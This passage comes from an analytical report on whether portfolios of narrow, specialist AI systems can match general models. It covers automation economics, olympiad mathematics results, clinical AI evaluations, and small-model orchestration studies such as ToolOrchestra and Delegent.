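The systems cost $1 billion a year in both cases, so the base model is worth up to the difference in savings, about $2.3 billion a year.

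The example treats the value of each task as fixed, but the tasks that haven't been automated become more valuable as the others get cheaper. Suppose the 1,000 tasks are all the work in an economy that needs them in fixed proportions, and people can move freely from automated tasks to the rest. With 100 custom systems, the economy could produce 2.8 times as much as before, even after setting aside the labor that the systems require. It would also need 2.8 times as much of every remaining task. The value of the 200th task would then rise from $5 million to $14 million, enough to justify a system.

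If the economy keeps adding systems until no more are worth building, it ends up with about 380, which cover 87 percent of the original value. By then, half of all labor goes into building and maintaining them. So growth raises coverage well above 69 percent, but coverage still falls short of the high nineties when custom systems are expensive.

### Barnett's one big lump

Matthew Barnett argued for a shared base in his 2023 revision of Drexler's proposal, using much larger numbers. If automating each task, such as translating, stacking boxes or driving, cost $1 trillion, companies would start with the most profitable task and automate the others over decades, as they could afford them. If instead a general model cost $999 billion to create and $1 billion to adapt to each task, the first task would still cost $1 trillion, but a thousand tasks would cost about $2 trillion instead of $1,000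 trillion. Society would then go quickly from automating almost nothing to automating almost anything, in what Barnett called one big "lump".

The arithmetic is right, but the lump is sudden only if the general model becomes useful all at once. Barnett granted that generality comes in degrees, and that it increased from GPT-2 to GPT-3 to GPT-4. He guessed that going from a model barely general enough for a few valuable tasks to one that could do almost everything would take between 100,000 and 10 billion times as much training computation. Computation for the leading models has been growing four- to fivefold a year. At that pace, a 100,000-fold increase would take seven or eight years and a 10-billion-fold increase 14 to 17, though better algorithms could shorten both. Either would be fast compared with past automation, but companies would have time to automate many tasks along the way.

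Barnett also expected specialized systems to survive because general models cost more to run. Once developers have adapted a general model to a task, they will want to shrink it as much as they can without making it worse at that task. He thought a small model could probably handle translation, whereas an AI chief executive might need to be as general as possible.

Shrinking a model also costs money, so it is worthwhile only for tasks with enough requests. If a small model saves a tenth of a cent per request, a task with a billion requests a year saves $1 million, but a task with a thousand requests saves a dollar. Experiments with small models have since measured the actual savings. Running costs alone would favor specialist systems for the busiest tasks and a general model for the many rare ones. But if the rare tasks stay with the general model, the portfolio still depends on it for the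 work that is hardest to cover.

### Tasks without enough data

A shared base may do little for tasks that leave few records. Farboodi, Koh and Xia (2026), in *Data-Driven Automation*, built a mathematical model in which data comes from doing the work. Each time a person or a machine performs a task, the stock of data about it grows, and machines get better at it:

machine productivity = f × D^η

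Here D is the amount of data and f measures how much the task benefits from it. The exponent η lies between 0 and 1, so each additional record helps less than the one before. At η = 0.2, doubling the data makes machines about 15 percent more productive. Businesses switch to machines when that becomes cheaper than paying people.

If tasks share no data, the outcome depends on σ, which measures how readily producers shift between tasks. Machines eventually take over every task if σ is at most 1/η. Since 1/η is always above one, the evidence that σ is below one points to full automation. Tasks that machines do badly hold back output, so more effort goes into them, which produces the data that machines need. Farboodi and colleagues remark that workers are in effect training the machines that replace them.

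The last part of the process can be extremely slow. The share of tasks left to people eventually shrinks in proportion to *t* raised to the power −η/(1 − η), where *t* is time. At η = 0.2, an illustrative value that the economists did not measure, reducing the human share to a tenth takes 10,000 times as long as has already passed, compared with ten times as long at η = 0.5. In one of their simulations, automation advances quickly until machines do about 95 percent of tasks, then becomes very slow. Machines could do the remaining tasks, but people keep them because human labor is cheaper there.

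This result assumes a fixed stock of machines. If the economy can accumulate more of them, growth becomes explosive in the model. The model is also purely theoretical, so it can explain why the last few percent might take so long but can't predict how long they will take.

It also assumes that ordinary work leaves usable records, but a plumber's visit may leave only an invoice. Farboodi and colleagues call this a "cold start" problem. AI companies already pay lawyers, doctors and bankers to produce training examples, and the economists think that enough such examples, along with more recording of workplaces, may solve it. But someone has to pay for the examples before the system earns anything, which adds to the fixed cost of the task.

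Pooling records helps with events that are rare in any one place, but not with events that have happened only a few times anywhere. For example, ten thousand elevators that each jam four times in ten years produce 4,000 jams a year to learn from.

Data from one task can also improve performance at another. In the model, full automation follows for any values of σ and η if every task benefits from every other task's data, directly or through a chain of other tasks. Separately trained specialist systems give up these benefits, which a shared base model can capture. How far the benefits extend is uncertain. Farboodi and colleagues cite evidence that training on one kind of classification helps with similar work but has mixed effects on other kinds. If the benefits stay mostly within a core of data-rich industries, machines could take over those industries quickly but the rest of the economy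 more slowly.

### If AI built the specialist systems

Drexler expected services to build other services, which would lower engineering costs. Svanberg and colleagues came closest to testing how much this would help. When they assumed engineering costs were a fifth as high, the share of vision work worth automating at individual firms rose from 23 percent to at most 33 percent. Even a $1,000 system would not be worth building for some tasks at small firms with low wages. They found that costs have to fall exponentially for coverage to rise linearly.

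These results are less discouraging if AI builds the systems, because it could reduce costs by orders of magnitude. A fivefold cut still leaves about $570,000 of engineering over five years, whereas a thousandfold cut would leave less than $3,000. In the example of the thousand tasks, AI that lowered the price of a custom system from $10 million to $1 million a year would make every task worth automating, even if the systems had no common base. That AI would itself be the large shared expense, and it would have to be fairly general to build the narrow systems that customers would use.

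Cheap engineering would not supply missing data or remove the work at each customer's site. The bakery would still need a camera, a test with its own flour and someone to deal with mistakes. An AI developer might generate simulated examples or plan the installation, but neither study estimates how much that would save.

Fixed costs alone therefore severely limit a portfolio of narrow systems only if every firm has to build its own. In that case, the systems could cover an estimated share of vision work from about 11 percent to 49 percent, depending on the method and on how cheap the engineering is. With one system per task for the whole economy, the estimates are 88 and 99.6 percent, so narrow systems could cover nearly all of this work if vendors managed to sell each one widely. Unusual tasks with few customers and few records would still be hard to pay for.

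## Specialist and general systems in olympiad mathematics and medicine

Even when a vendor can afford to build a specialist system, customers have little reason to buy it if a general model does the task better. When Drexler wrote his report, a system built for one task was usually the best at it. Mathematics and medicine are good places to check whether that is still true, because people have tested both kinds of system on similar problems.

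### From silver to full marks in mathematics

The International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO) is a yearly contest for students under 20. Contestants write proofs for six problems over two sessions of 4.5 hours each. Each problem is worth seven points, so a perfect score is 42. The problems come from algebra, number theory, geometry and combinatorics, which deals with counting and arranging things.

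In 2024, Google DeepMind used two specialist systems on the problems. AlphaGeometry 2 handled geometry and AlphaProof handled the rest. AlphaProof writes its proofs in Lean, a formal language that lets a computer check every step. It combines a pretrained language model with AlphaZero, the learning method behind the company's chess and Go programs, according to The Decoder's *Google DeepMind's latest AI models might bring us one step closer*. The system searches for steps that pass Lean's checks and learns from the proofs that succeed.

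People had to translate the problems by hand into formal language before AlphaProof and AlphaGeometry 2 could work on them (Google DeepMind, 2024). The systems then solved one problem within minutes and took up to three days on the others. AlphaProof solved two algebra problems and one number theory problem, including the hardest in the contest, which only five students solved. AlphaGeometry 2 solved the geometry problem. Neither system solved either of the two combinatorics problems. The mathematicians Timothy Gowers and Joseph Myers scored the proofs by the contest's rules and awarded 28 points in total, one short of a gold medal, which 58 of the 609 contestants won.

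A year later, the company used an advanced version of Gemini Deep Think, a general language model that reasons at length before it answers. According to VentureBeat, it explores several possible solutions at the same time. It read the official problems and wrote its proofs in ordinary language within the contest's 4.5-hour limit. Google DeepMind (2025) reported that it solved five of the six problems perfectly, earning 35 points and a gold-medal score. The olympiad's own graders marked the proofs, and its president, Gregor Dolinar, confirmed the result. OpenAI announced the same score for one of its models, and Willison (2025) noted that both models failed only on the sixth problem.

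The comparison is imperfect because the two years had different problems and the systems may have used very different amounts of computing power. Google DeepMind also prepared this version of Gemini for olympiad problems with extra training on theorem-proving data, a collection of good solutions, and general tips.

Still, the general model didn't need the problems translated by hand, whereas the specialist systems did. That translation is integration work that only someone who understands the mathematics can do. One model also handled every branch of the contest. According to The Decoder's *Google DeepMind's Gemini wins Mathematical Olympiad gold using only natural language*, the problems it solved included combinatorics, where the specialist systems had scored nothing.

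AlphaProof kept one advantage, which is that a computer can check its proofs, whereas Gemini's needed expert graders. Someone still has to check that the translation states the right problem, but after that nobody needs to read the proof to know it is valid.

At the July 2026 olympiad in Shanghai, seven of the 666 contestants earned full marks. Huawei said its system Celia also earned full marks, and Xiaohongshu, the company behind the RedNote app, said the same of its language model dots-note-3.0. The Straits Times' *AI catches up with humans to score 100% at top maths contest* (2026) reports that the companies received the problems after the students had finished and had to submit solutions by a deadline. Xiaohongshu said that nobody intervened while its model worked and that the organizers graded the results. Jurnalul's *Premieră mondială* (2026) also describes both scores as officially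 graded. But The Straits Times attributes the scores only to the companies and quotes no confirmation like the one Dolinar gave in 2025.

The investor Deedy Das gave the same problems to four other models, from OpenAI, Anthropic, Axiom Math and Moonshot AI, and said that all four scored 42. These results are weaker evidence because, according to Jurnalul, agents based on Anthropic's model Claude graded the answers, including those from Anthropic's own entry.

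If the scores are right, the olympiad can no longer show whether specialist or general systems are better. The system from Axiom Math, a start-up that specializes in mathematical AI, reached the same maximum score as the general models.

### Clinical tools against general models

Specialized medical systems used to be far ahead of general models. *Do We Still Need Clinical Language Models?* (2023) reports that models with only 345 million parameters, trained on clinical notes, substantially outperformed general models that worked from instructions and a few examples. In *Answering real-world clinical questions using large language model based systems* (2024), general models gave relevant, evidence-based answers to 2 to 10 percent of the questions. OpenEvidence, which searches the medical literature and cites what it finds, did so for 24 percent, and ChatRWD, which runs new comparisons of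 patient data on request, did so for 58 percent. The size of this gap is doubtful because the reviewers could tell which system had written each answer and some of the researchers worked for the company behind ChatRWD.

Two years later, *Expert Evaluation of Clinical AI Tools on Real Point-of-Care Clinical Queries* (Feng, Patel and colleagues, 2026) compared OpenEvidence with GPT-5.5, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.8, all of which could search the web. The study used 620 questions that doctors had typed into OpenEvidence during one week in June 2026, lightly reworded for privacy. One doctor asked whether statins affect cognitive decline in older adults.

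For each question, a doctor in the matching specialty saw two identically formatted answers, without knowing which systems wrote them, and said which was better on five measures. 149 doctors made 1,156 comparisons. A system's score is the percentage of comparisons it won minus the percentage it lost, so a system that won 50 percent, tied 30 percent and lost 20 percent would score 30.

| | OpenEvidence | Gemini 3.1 Pro | Claude Opus 4.8 | GPT-5.5 |
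|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 24.7 | −2.1 | −1.5 | −21.1 |
| Clinical usefulness | 29.6 | 3.5 | −13.7 | −19.4 |
| Quality of sources | 38.8 | −2.7 | −14.1 | −22.1 |
| Completeness | 30.9 | 3.1 | −3.8 | −30.2 |
| Ease of checking | 26.2 | 0.5 | −8.6 | −18.0 |

These scores come from doctors who saw only the text of the answers. OpenEvidence's lead was larger among those who also saw the citations. However, the doctors often considered two answers equally accurate. They found OpenEvidence more accurate than GPT-5.5 in 45 percent of comparisons, less accurate in 15 percent, and equally accurate in the other 40 percent.

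Doctors tended to prefer longer answers, and GPT-5.5 wrote the shorter one in 83 percent of its comparisons, which probably explains part of its poor result. OpenEvidence came out ahead even when its answer was shorter, so length doesn't explain its lead.

A bigger concern is that OpenEvidence helped plan the data collection, ran the survey and paid the doctors. The researchers had no affiliation with the company, and their statistician did not know which system was which. But only 1.2 percent of the 12,000 doctors whom OpenEvidence emailed completed the evaluation. Doctors with OpenEvidence accounts favored it more strongly, though those without accounts also preferred it. The typical comparison took about two minutes, which left little time to look anything up, so the accuracy score mostly reflects which answer a specialist found more convincing.

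The same month, Eric Oermann and colleagues at NYU Langone published the opposite result in *Nature Medicine*. According to Spichak's *Generalist Versus Specialist* (2026), they compared three general models, Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, with OpenEvidence and a rival clinical tool, UpToDate Expert AI. The general models did better on 500 questions from two public benchmarks, as judged by three AI models. Peer reviewers objected that the general models could have seen the answers during training. The team then added 100 questions from practicing doctors, and three physicians from a panel of 12 graded each answer without knowing which system wrote it. The general models again did better. OpenEvidence called for a retraction and alleged an undisclosed conflict of interest, but Oermann stands by the study.

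Feng and colleagues point out that the 100 questions came from an institution's own version of ChatGPT. Each kind of system therefore did better on questions from its own users. Doctors may well ask each kind different questions, in which case both results could be right.

To check for this, Feng and colleagues also used 187 questions from OpenAI's HealthBench benchmark. OpenEvidence's accuracy score dropped from 24.7 to 14.1 but was still the highest. The NYU team, which used AI judges, had found the general models ahead on HealthBench. Such judges can be biased, and GPT-5.5 rated its own answers much more highly than the doctors did. But the AI judges in that experiment generally agreed with the doctors about which system was best, so bias alone can't explain why the two studies disagree.

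Another test does not rely on the users of any one product. For *First, do NOHARM*, Wu, Nateghi Haredasht and colleagues (2025) built 100 cases from doctors' messages asking specialists about real patients. Specialists rated the benefit and harm of 4,249 possible actions, such as ordering a urine test, so a system's score depends on what it recommends, not how well it writes. In tests from 2026, the researchers compared 20 prominent language models with four widely used clinical tools.

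The advice could have caused severe harm in 2.9 to 24.6 percent of cases, depending on the system, compared with 37 percent for doing nothing. More than 80 percent of the severe errors were omissions, such as failing to suggest a test the patient needed. The four clinical tools had the lowest error rates. When the prompt encouraged complete recommendations, the general models improved and the clinical tools got worse, but the clinical tools as a group still beat the four best general models.

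On balance, this evidence favors the clinical tools, but it doesn't show that a model has to be narrow to do well. The tools look up medical sources and give them to a language model, which writes the answer. Neither study separates the effect of the model's training from that of the search and the choice of sources. In the terms used for the hotel, a clinical tool may be closer to a role-specialized agent with very good medical sources than to a specialist system.

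Medical training alone has produced weaker results. In *Benchmarking large language models for HIV medical decision support*, most medical language models did no better than several general ones. The researchers caution that the models also differed in age and size, so the result doesn't show that medical training is useless.

### What a benchmark win leaves untested

In a randomized study by Wu and colleagues, 101 doctors each wrote treatment plans for six cases. The doctors did better when they had access to AI, but they often left out valuable recommendations it made, and they scored lower than many AI systems working alone.

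A similar problem occurs in real clinics. Kucharski's *Benchmark bickering* describes a study of an AI tool used in almost 1,500 patient visits at Kenyan clinics. The tool's recommendations agreed with local guidelines in 99 percent of cases, but clinicians ignored just over 60 percent of its suggested changes to their notes. When they did act on a suggestion, they were more likely to adopt a harmful one than a beneficial one.

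Members of the public have trouble too. Bean, Payne and colleagues (2026) found in *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public* that language models working alone identified a relevant condition in about 95 percent of test scenarios, but people using the same models did so in fewer than 35 percent. Those models are now old, and newer ones may be better at asking the right questions.

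Marzyeh Ghassemi, a researcher at MIT, told Spichak that there isn't enough evidence to claim that any of these systems improves patients' health. The dispute over which one answers best is therefore weak evidence of how much of a doctor's work they can cover. If a doctor still has to decide which recommendations to follow, the system does only part of the consultation, and the part left to the doctor may be where mistakes are most likely.

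### Where purpose-built systems still lead

AlphaFold predicts the three-dimensional positions of a protein's atoms from its amino acid sequence, a task that is hard to do in words. It learned from more than 100,000 structures that scientists had worked out in laboratories. A chatbot can explain why a protein's shape matters, but that knowledge isn't enough to place thousands of atoms. A general model would do better to run AlphaFold and explain the result. Weather models do a similar job, turning grids of temperature, wind and pressure into grids for later hours.

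That argument rests on the form of the task, not on a comparison between AlphaFold and a chatbot. Medicine offers some direct tests. MedGemma is a medical version of Google's general model Gemma 3. In *An open vision-language model for diverse medical applications*, it outperformed much larger general models on medical image tasks. The most expensive model in the comparison cost 500 times as much to run as the 4-billion-parameter version of MedGemma. MedGemma also remained almost as good as Gemma 3 at general tasks, so its results are better evidence for extra training on medical data than for narrow systems.

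*Mapping Clinical Intent in Internet Hospitals* reports that a narrow system with about 100 million parameters sorted patients' requests for an online hospital better than both a general language model with 7 billion parameters and a medical one. The comparison was uneven because only the small system had trained on the hospital's own data, which is also why it won. The task was to apply the hospital's administrative categories, and knowing how a diabetes drug works doesn't show which category a refill request belongs in. The study didn't test whether a large model would do as well after the same training.

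Even within one subject, the kind of output affects whether a specialist or a general model does better. In *PsychiatryBench*, MedGemma beat nearly all the general models at classifying specific disorders, where the answer comes from a fixed list. But it scored 81.7 percent on writing patient care plans, while the best general models scored about 96 percent. A plan has to combine the diagnosis with the patient's other illnesses, circumstances and wishes, so broad knowledge and long reasoning help.

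Olympiad problems resemble the care plans in this respect, because they are stated in words and a proof can use ideas from any area of mathematics. Clinical questions fall in between, because their answers are open-ended but depend heavily on finding the right study or guideline, which a specialized search can do.

Adam Rodman, a physician who worked on the NOHARM study, already divides his questions between specialist and general systems. He told Spichak that he uses OpenEvidence to look up something simple, like a drug dose, but takes a tricky case to a general model. Rodman himself chooses which system to use, and the cases he takes to the general model are the ones that would be hardest to build a specialist system for.

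## Small specialized models under a trained orchestrator

Rodman himself chooses which questions go to a clinical tool and which to a general model, but software could make that choice too. In the most promising engineering work on portfolios, a language model serves as the orchestrator and sends each part of a job to a tool or model that can do it well and cheaply. Much of the work could then go to small models, which cost far less to run than *frontier models*, the most capable general models of their day.

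A small model can still be a general one. Qwen3-8B, a freely available language model with 8 billion parameters, answers questions about law, cooking and chemistry, though not as well as a larger model. Engineers can turn it into a specialist system by fine-tuning it, which means training it further on examples of one task. If a small model does a task well without fine-tuning, the task doesn't need a large model, but it may still need a general one.

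### The argument for small models

*Small Language Models are the Future of Agentic AI* (Belcak, Heinrich and colleagues, 2025), a position paper from the chip company NVIDIA, argues for using small language models in AI agents. An agent here is a program in which a language model uses tools over many steps to finish a job. Most of the model's work in such a program is narrow and repetitive. For example, an agent that processes expense claims may use the model to find the date on a receipt ten thousand times and never need unrelated abilities such as writing poetry.

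Engineers usually give this work to role-specialized agents, but Belcak and colleagues argue that a small model fine-tuned for the same requests would be good enough. It might even be more reliable, because the surrounding code requires answers in one exact format and engineers can train a small model on that format alone.

They count a language model as small if it runs fast enough for one user on an ordinary consumer device, which in 2025 meant most models with fewer than 10 billion parameters. By their figures, running a model with 7 billion parameters takes 10 to 30 times less time, energy and computation than running one with 70 to 175 billion. They took this range from a survey and three web articles rather than measuring it. The range is plausible because the larger models are 10 to 25 times the size, and the computation per word is roughly proportional to size.

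Belcak and colleagues also estimated what share of the calls to large models in three open-source agent programs could go to small models instead. Their estimates were 60 percent for MetaGPT, which imitates a software company with a product manager, an architect, an engineer and a tester; 40 percent for Open Operator, which automates workflows; and 70 percent for Cradle, which operates ordinary computer programs by looking at the screen and simulating clicks. For each program, they listed the kinds of calls it makes, judged which ones looked routine, and gave a percentage. These figures are educated guesses, because the researchers didn't replace any calls to test them.

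Even if the guesses are right, the share of calls that small models can take over doesn't show how much of the difficult work they can do. Suppose a program makes 100 calls that cost a dollar each, and small models handle 60 of them at a twentieth of the price. The bill falls from $100 to $43, and $40 of that still goes to the large model. In MetaGPT, the large model's work would still include designing the software's architecture, adapting plans and debugging. Belcak and colleagues recommend mixed systems for this reason, with small models as the default and a large one for jobs that need general reasoning.

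They also answer several objections. One is that a large model understands language better, so it should beat a small one of the same generation at any task, however narrow. They reply that fine-tuning and extra reasoning time can make up the difference, and that agents break complex problems into subtasks so simple that broad understanding hardly helps.

The last reply assumes that something can break up the problem. In one of the two proposed designs, a large model can do this, and in the other, a programmer does it in advance, which makes the system a fixed workflow. Both designs leave open how a collection of small specialists would plan an unfamiliar job.

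Another objection is that a provider can keep a general model's processors busy with requests from all its customers, while a specialist's processors sit idle when nobody needs that specialist. If a small model costs a twentieth as much per request on busy hardware, it loses that advantage when its hardware is in use only 5 percent of the time. Belcak and colleagues accept the objection as valid and consider the question open.

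### From logged requests to specialist systems

Belcak and colleagues propose a way to convert an existing agent from a large model to small ones:

1. Record the requests the agent sends to the large model, and the answers.
2. Remove personal and confidential information.
3. Group similar requests into tasks.
4. Choose a small model for each task.
5. Fine-tune it on the records, sometimes by training it to copy the large model's answers.
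6. Repeat as new records arrive.

This solves part of the "cold start" problem that Farboodi and colleagues described, because the general model does the task from the first day and leaves usable records. But the paper's rule of thumb is that fine-tuning needs 10,000 to 100,000 examples, and a task that comes up five times a day would take more than five years to produce 10,000. The method therefore suits common tasks, and rare ones stay with the large model unless many businesses pool their records.

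### How ToolOrchestra works

Belcak was also on the NVIDIA-led team that trained a small model, Orchestrator-8B, to direct larger ones. The team started with Qwen3-8B (Su, Diao and colleagues, 2025, *ToolOrchestra*).

Orchestrator-8B works in a loop of up to 50 turns. It reasons about what the problem still requires, picks a tool or another model, writes a request, and reads the reply. It then either makes another request or gives its answer. To help it choose, it gets a short description of each model's strengths and weaknesses. Another language model wrote these descriptions after looking at how each model had done on ten sample tasks.

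The team trained it by reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts a task several times and the training makes the choices in high-scoring attempts more likely. Each attempt gets a score:

score = p₁m₁ + p₂m₂ + p₃m₃ + … if the answer is correct, and 0 if it is wrong

The *m*'s measure accuracy, low cost, speed, and how often the attempt used each tool. The formula rescales each one so that the lowest value among the attempts becomes 0 and the highest becomes 1. The *p*'s are weights between 0 and 1 that represent how much the user cares about each measure.

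Suppose a user gives accuracy a weight of 1, cost a weight of 0.5, and everything else 0. The model makes three attempts. The first is correct and costs 10 cents, the second is correct and costs 30 cents, and the third is wrong and costs 5 cents. On the rescaled measure of low cost, they get 0.8, 0 and 1. A wrong answer scores 0 regardless of its cost, so the total scores are 1.4, 1 and 0, with an average of 0.8. Training strongly encourages the choices in the first attempt, slightly encourages those in the second, and discourages those in the third.

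The weights can also favor particular tools. In one of the paper's examples, an employee with confidential files wants to avoid sending data to outside services, so the local search tool and the models that can run on the company's own servers get a weight of 1.

Some of the training problems came from an existing collection. For the rest, language models generated databases, tools and 4,063 tasks in ten fields, including medicine, finance and railways. The team kept changing the prices and the set of available tools so that Orchestrator-8B couldn't memorize which model to call.

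### What the orchestrator achieved and what it called

Su and colleagues tested the system on three benchmarks. Humanity's Last Exam (HLE) consists of very hard academic questions, and they used only those without images. FRAMES has 824 questions that each require combining facts from 2 to 15 Wikipedia articles. In τ²-Bench, the system uses a company's software to help a simulated customer of an airline, a shop or a telephone company. The table gives scores in percent, with costs averaged over the first two benchmarks. "Basic tools" are search, a program that runs code, and functions such as looking up a flight.

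| System | HLE | FRAMES | τ²-Bench | Cost per problem |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Orchestrator-8B, tools and other models | 37.1 | 76.3 | 80.2 | 9.2 cents |
| GPT-5, basic tools | 35.1 | 74.0 | 77.7 | 30.2 cents |
| GPT-5, tools and other models | 21.2 | 57.5 | 62.3 | 17.8 cents |
| Untrained Qwen3-8B, tools and other models | 30.6 | 68.9 | 72.3 | 27.6 cents |
| Untrained Qwen3-8B, basic tools | 4.7 | 26.5 | 40.7 | 1.3 cents |

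Orchestrator-8B slightly outperformed GPT-5, then a frontier model, at less than a third of the cost. Its lead on τ²-Bench is doubtful because OpenAI reported a score of 84.2 percent for GPT-5, which Su and colleagues couldn't reproduce.

GPT-5 is a good general model but evidently not a good orchestrator. It did worse when it could call other models, because it passed too much of the work to the weaker GPT-5-mini.

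The two rows for the untrained Qwen3-8B help separate the effect of training from that of the other models. With basic tools alone, it scored 4.7 percent on HLE. Access to the other models raised this to 30.6 percent, and orchestration training added 6.5 points while cutting the cost by two thirds. So most of the system's ability came from the models it could call, and training mainly taught it to use them economically.

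Most of those models were general. On average, Orchestrator-8B made these calls for each problem:

| What it called | Kind | Calls per problem |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | General, frontier | 1.6 |
| GPT-5-mini | General | 1.7 |
| Qwen3-32B | General | 1.3 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | General | 0.0 |
| Qwen2.5-Coder-32B | Specialist in programming | 0.2 |
| Qwen2.5-Math, two sizes | Specialist in mathematics | 0.1 |
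| Local and web search | Tool | 2.5 |
| Program that runs code | Tool | 0.8 |

More than nine in ten of the orchestrator's calls to other models went to general ones. The paper also lists GPT-5 among the "specialized" models because the orchestrator can ask it to write code, but that only makes it a role-specialized agent. ToolOrchestra is good evidence that a small model can direct a job, but weak evidence for a portfolio of specialist systems, because the orchestrator rarely used the ones it had.

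### Fixed procedures in small models

*Compiling Agentic Workflows into LLM Weights* (Dennis, Patil and colleagues, 2026) describes systems that are closer to a true portfolio, because once built they use neither an orchestrator nor a frontier model. The researchers drew flowcharts for booking travel, fixing problems with Zoom video calls, and handling insurance claims. The insurance flowchart has 55 steps and 2,381 routes from start to finish. Claude Sonnet 4.5, a general model from Anthropic, wrote thousands of sample conversations that followed different routes, and the researchers fine-tuned small models on these conversations. The finished models don't need to be given the flowchart, because they have learned the procedure from the examples.

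The researchers then ran 200 simulated conversations for each system and procedure. The main comparison was with Claude Sonnet 4.5, which had the whole flowchart in its instructions. Claude also played the customers and graded the conversations from 1 to 5 on measures such as completing the task and coping with changes. The fine-tuned 8-billion-parameter models for Zoom and insurance scored 87 to 98 percent as high as Claude. The 3-billion-parameter travel model scored only about 82 percent as high on coping with complications and sounding natural. Grading by another company's model, GPT-4.1, produced a similar overall range.

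These percentages are inflated because the lowest possible grade is 1 out of 5, so a system that failed completely would still earn 20 percent of a perfect rival's grade. The failure rates are more informative. By Claude's grading, the small models failed to complete the task properly in 5.5 percent of travel conversations, 9 percent of insurance claims and 11 percent of Zoom problems. When Claude worked under a conventional orchestrator that gave it one step of the flowchart at a time, it failed in 24, 17 and 9 percent, respectively.

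Compared with Claude, the Zoom model was weakest on accurate information, which Dennis and colleagues attribute to a lack of broad knowledge. The travel model had similar trouble, telling a customer in a sample conversation that Kyoto's Gion Festival takes place in late May or early June. The festival is in July, but Claude gave the conversation full marks for completing the task.

Dennis and colleagues calculate that the small models cost less per conversation than Claude: 128 times less for travel, 296 times less for Zoom and 462 times less for insurance. A factor of about 65 comes from running a small model on a rented processor instead of paying Anthropic's prices. The rest comes from leaving out the flowchart, which Claude has to process again on every turn.

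The factor of 65 is based on a processor that is always busy, with dozens of requests running at once. Renting it at $2.50 an hour costs $60 a day, and a travel conversation with Claude costs about 13 cents. A business with fewer than about 450 such conversations a day would pay less by using Claude, unless it could share the processor with others.

For a specialist created this way, the sample conversations and the computing for fine-tuning cost $50 to $80 per procedure. Updating the model after the procedure changes takes 30 to 50 minutes on eight fast processors or a few hours on one. Svanberg and colleagues assumed $1,765,000 of engineering for each vision system. The two figures aren't directly comparable, because the lower one leaves out the people who draw the flowchart and test the result. It does support Drexler's expectation that AI could make new services cheaply, although the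 AI that made them here was a frontier general model.

### A frontier model with cheap assistants

In *Delegent* (Gu and Lin, 2026), a frontier model delegates only supporting tasks to small models. The frontier model, OpenAI's GPT-6.1-Sol, plans each job, writes the main code and gives the final answer. A small model on the user's own hardware finds the relevant files, runs tests or searches documents, then returns a short report. This saves money because a frontier model rereads everything it has seen so far at each step, and the reports reduce both the number of steps and the amount it has to read.

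On 50 long programming tasks, GPT-6.1-Sol solved 29 by itself at an average cost of $2.11. With a 27-billion-parameter Qwen model as its assistant, it again solved 29, and the average cost fell 67 percent to 70 cents. On 694 search questions, it answered 663 correctly with or without the assistant, and the assistant cut the cost by 59 percent.

These figures leave out the cost of the small model. Including it at market prices would reduce the saving on the programming tasks from 67 to 62 percent. Coordination also lengthened the typical programming task from 25 to 38 minutes.

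An assistant with only 2 billion parameters did almost as well, but only because GPT-6.1-Sol had a short instruction to delegate investigation and testing and to make the code changes itself. Without that instruction, GPT-6.1-Sol solved 22 tasks instead of 30 with the smaller assistant.

The instruction also accounts for much of the saving. When GPT-6.1-Sol followed it but used copies of itself as assistants, the cost still fell by 40 percent. Replacing the copies with small models saved another 27 percentage points. The savings were smaller with Claude Opus 5.5 in charge, at 31 percent, because that model plans before it acts and already does less legwork.

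Gu and Lin's results show that a frontier model can safely delegate much of its routine work to weaker models, but both assistants they tested were small general models used in a narrow role, not models trained for those tasks.

### Repeated procedures and unfamiliar cases

Small models did best when a person or a frontier model had already worked out what to do. In the study by Dennis and colleagues, a person drew the flowchart, and the test scenarios covered its routes. Nobody tested what the insurance model does with a claim that fits none of its 2,381 routes. In Delegent, the frontier model decides what information is needed, and the assistant finds it.

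Ruan, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *AORCHESTRA*, argue that no predefined set of agents can cover the variety of subtasks in open-ended work. Their orchestrator therefore creates a new agent for each subtask by writing its instructions, selecting the background information it needs, and choosing its tools and model. This is a flexible way to fill the gaps between Drexler's tiles, and it takes no training. It works because each new agent is a general model that the orchestrator gives a role for the subtask.

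The quality of the orchestrator also matters. Ruan and colleagues compared orchestrators on 165 questions from GAIA, a benchmark of practical problems that require web searches, files and several steps of reasoning. When Gemini 3 Flash, a general model from Google, directed the work and did the subtasks, it answered 80 percent correctly. When Qwen3-8B directed and Gemini did the subtasks, the score was 57 percent. Fine-tuning Qwen3-8B on about 2,000 examples of Gemini's orchestration raised the score to 68 percent. *Orchestra-o1* (2026), which describes an orchestrator for tasks that involve several kinds of media, reports scores of 72.8 percent with GPT-5 as the orchestrator and 26.3 percent with another model that had no training for the role.

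A small model can learn much about directing work, but on GAIA it scored lower than a stronger general model directing the same workers. Planning an unfamiliar job seems to be one of the last tasks that engineers can give a small model.

Unfamiliar work can become routine. Once a general model has handled a new kind of request thousands of times, engineers can train a specialist on the records and use the general model for newer problems. Over time, specialists might handle the great majority of requests. But a business that keeps meeting new problems would still need the general model, though perhaps less often each year.

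One hardware start-up is planning for this division of labor. *The Most Efficient Single-Chip Processor for the Next Token* (Manohararajah and Thangarasa, 2026) describes a chip that would run small specialized models alongside the processor running a frontier model. The start-up hasn't manufactured the chip yet.

### What happens without the general models

The models that Dennis and colleagues fine-tuned no longer use a frontier model, so they would keep working if frontier models became unavailable. They would gradually go out of date, though, because each change in a procedure requires new training conversations. People could write these, or a company could use recordings of its own staff, but either would take longer than having Claude write them.

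Delegent would lose most of its ability without a frontier model in charge. Gu and Lin gave their two small models 30 of the long programming tasks to do alone. The model with 27 billion parameters solved five, and the one with 2 billion solved none. GPT-6.1-Sol solved 29 of 50 alone. This is the most direct test of removing the frontier model in any of these projects, although fine-tuning the small models for programming might have improved their results.

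Su and colleagues never ran their trained orchestrator with only tools and specialist models. The untrained Qwen3-8B scored 4.7 percent on HLE with basic tools, but this is a poor substitute for that test because the model had neither the training nor the specialists.

Su and colleagues replaced all the models available to Orchestrator-8B at once. The new set excluded GPT-5 but included Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.1, other general models, and different specialists in code and mathematics. Orchestrator-8B's score fell from 37.1 to 22.0 percent on HLE and from 80.2 to 48.8 percent on τ²-Bench. They count this as a success because Orchestrator-8B still did better than every other orchestrator they tried with the new set.

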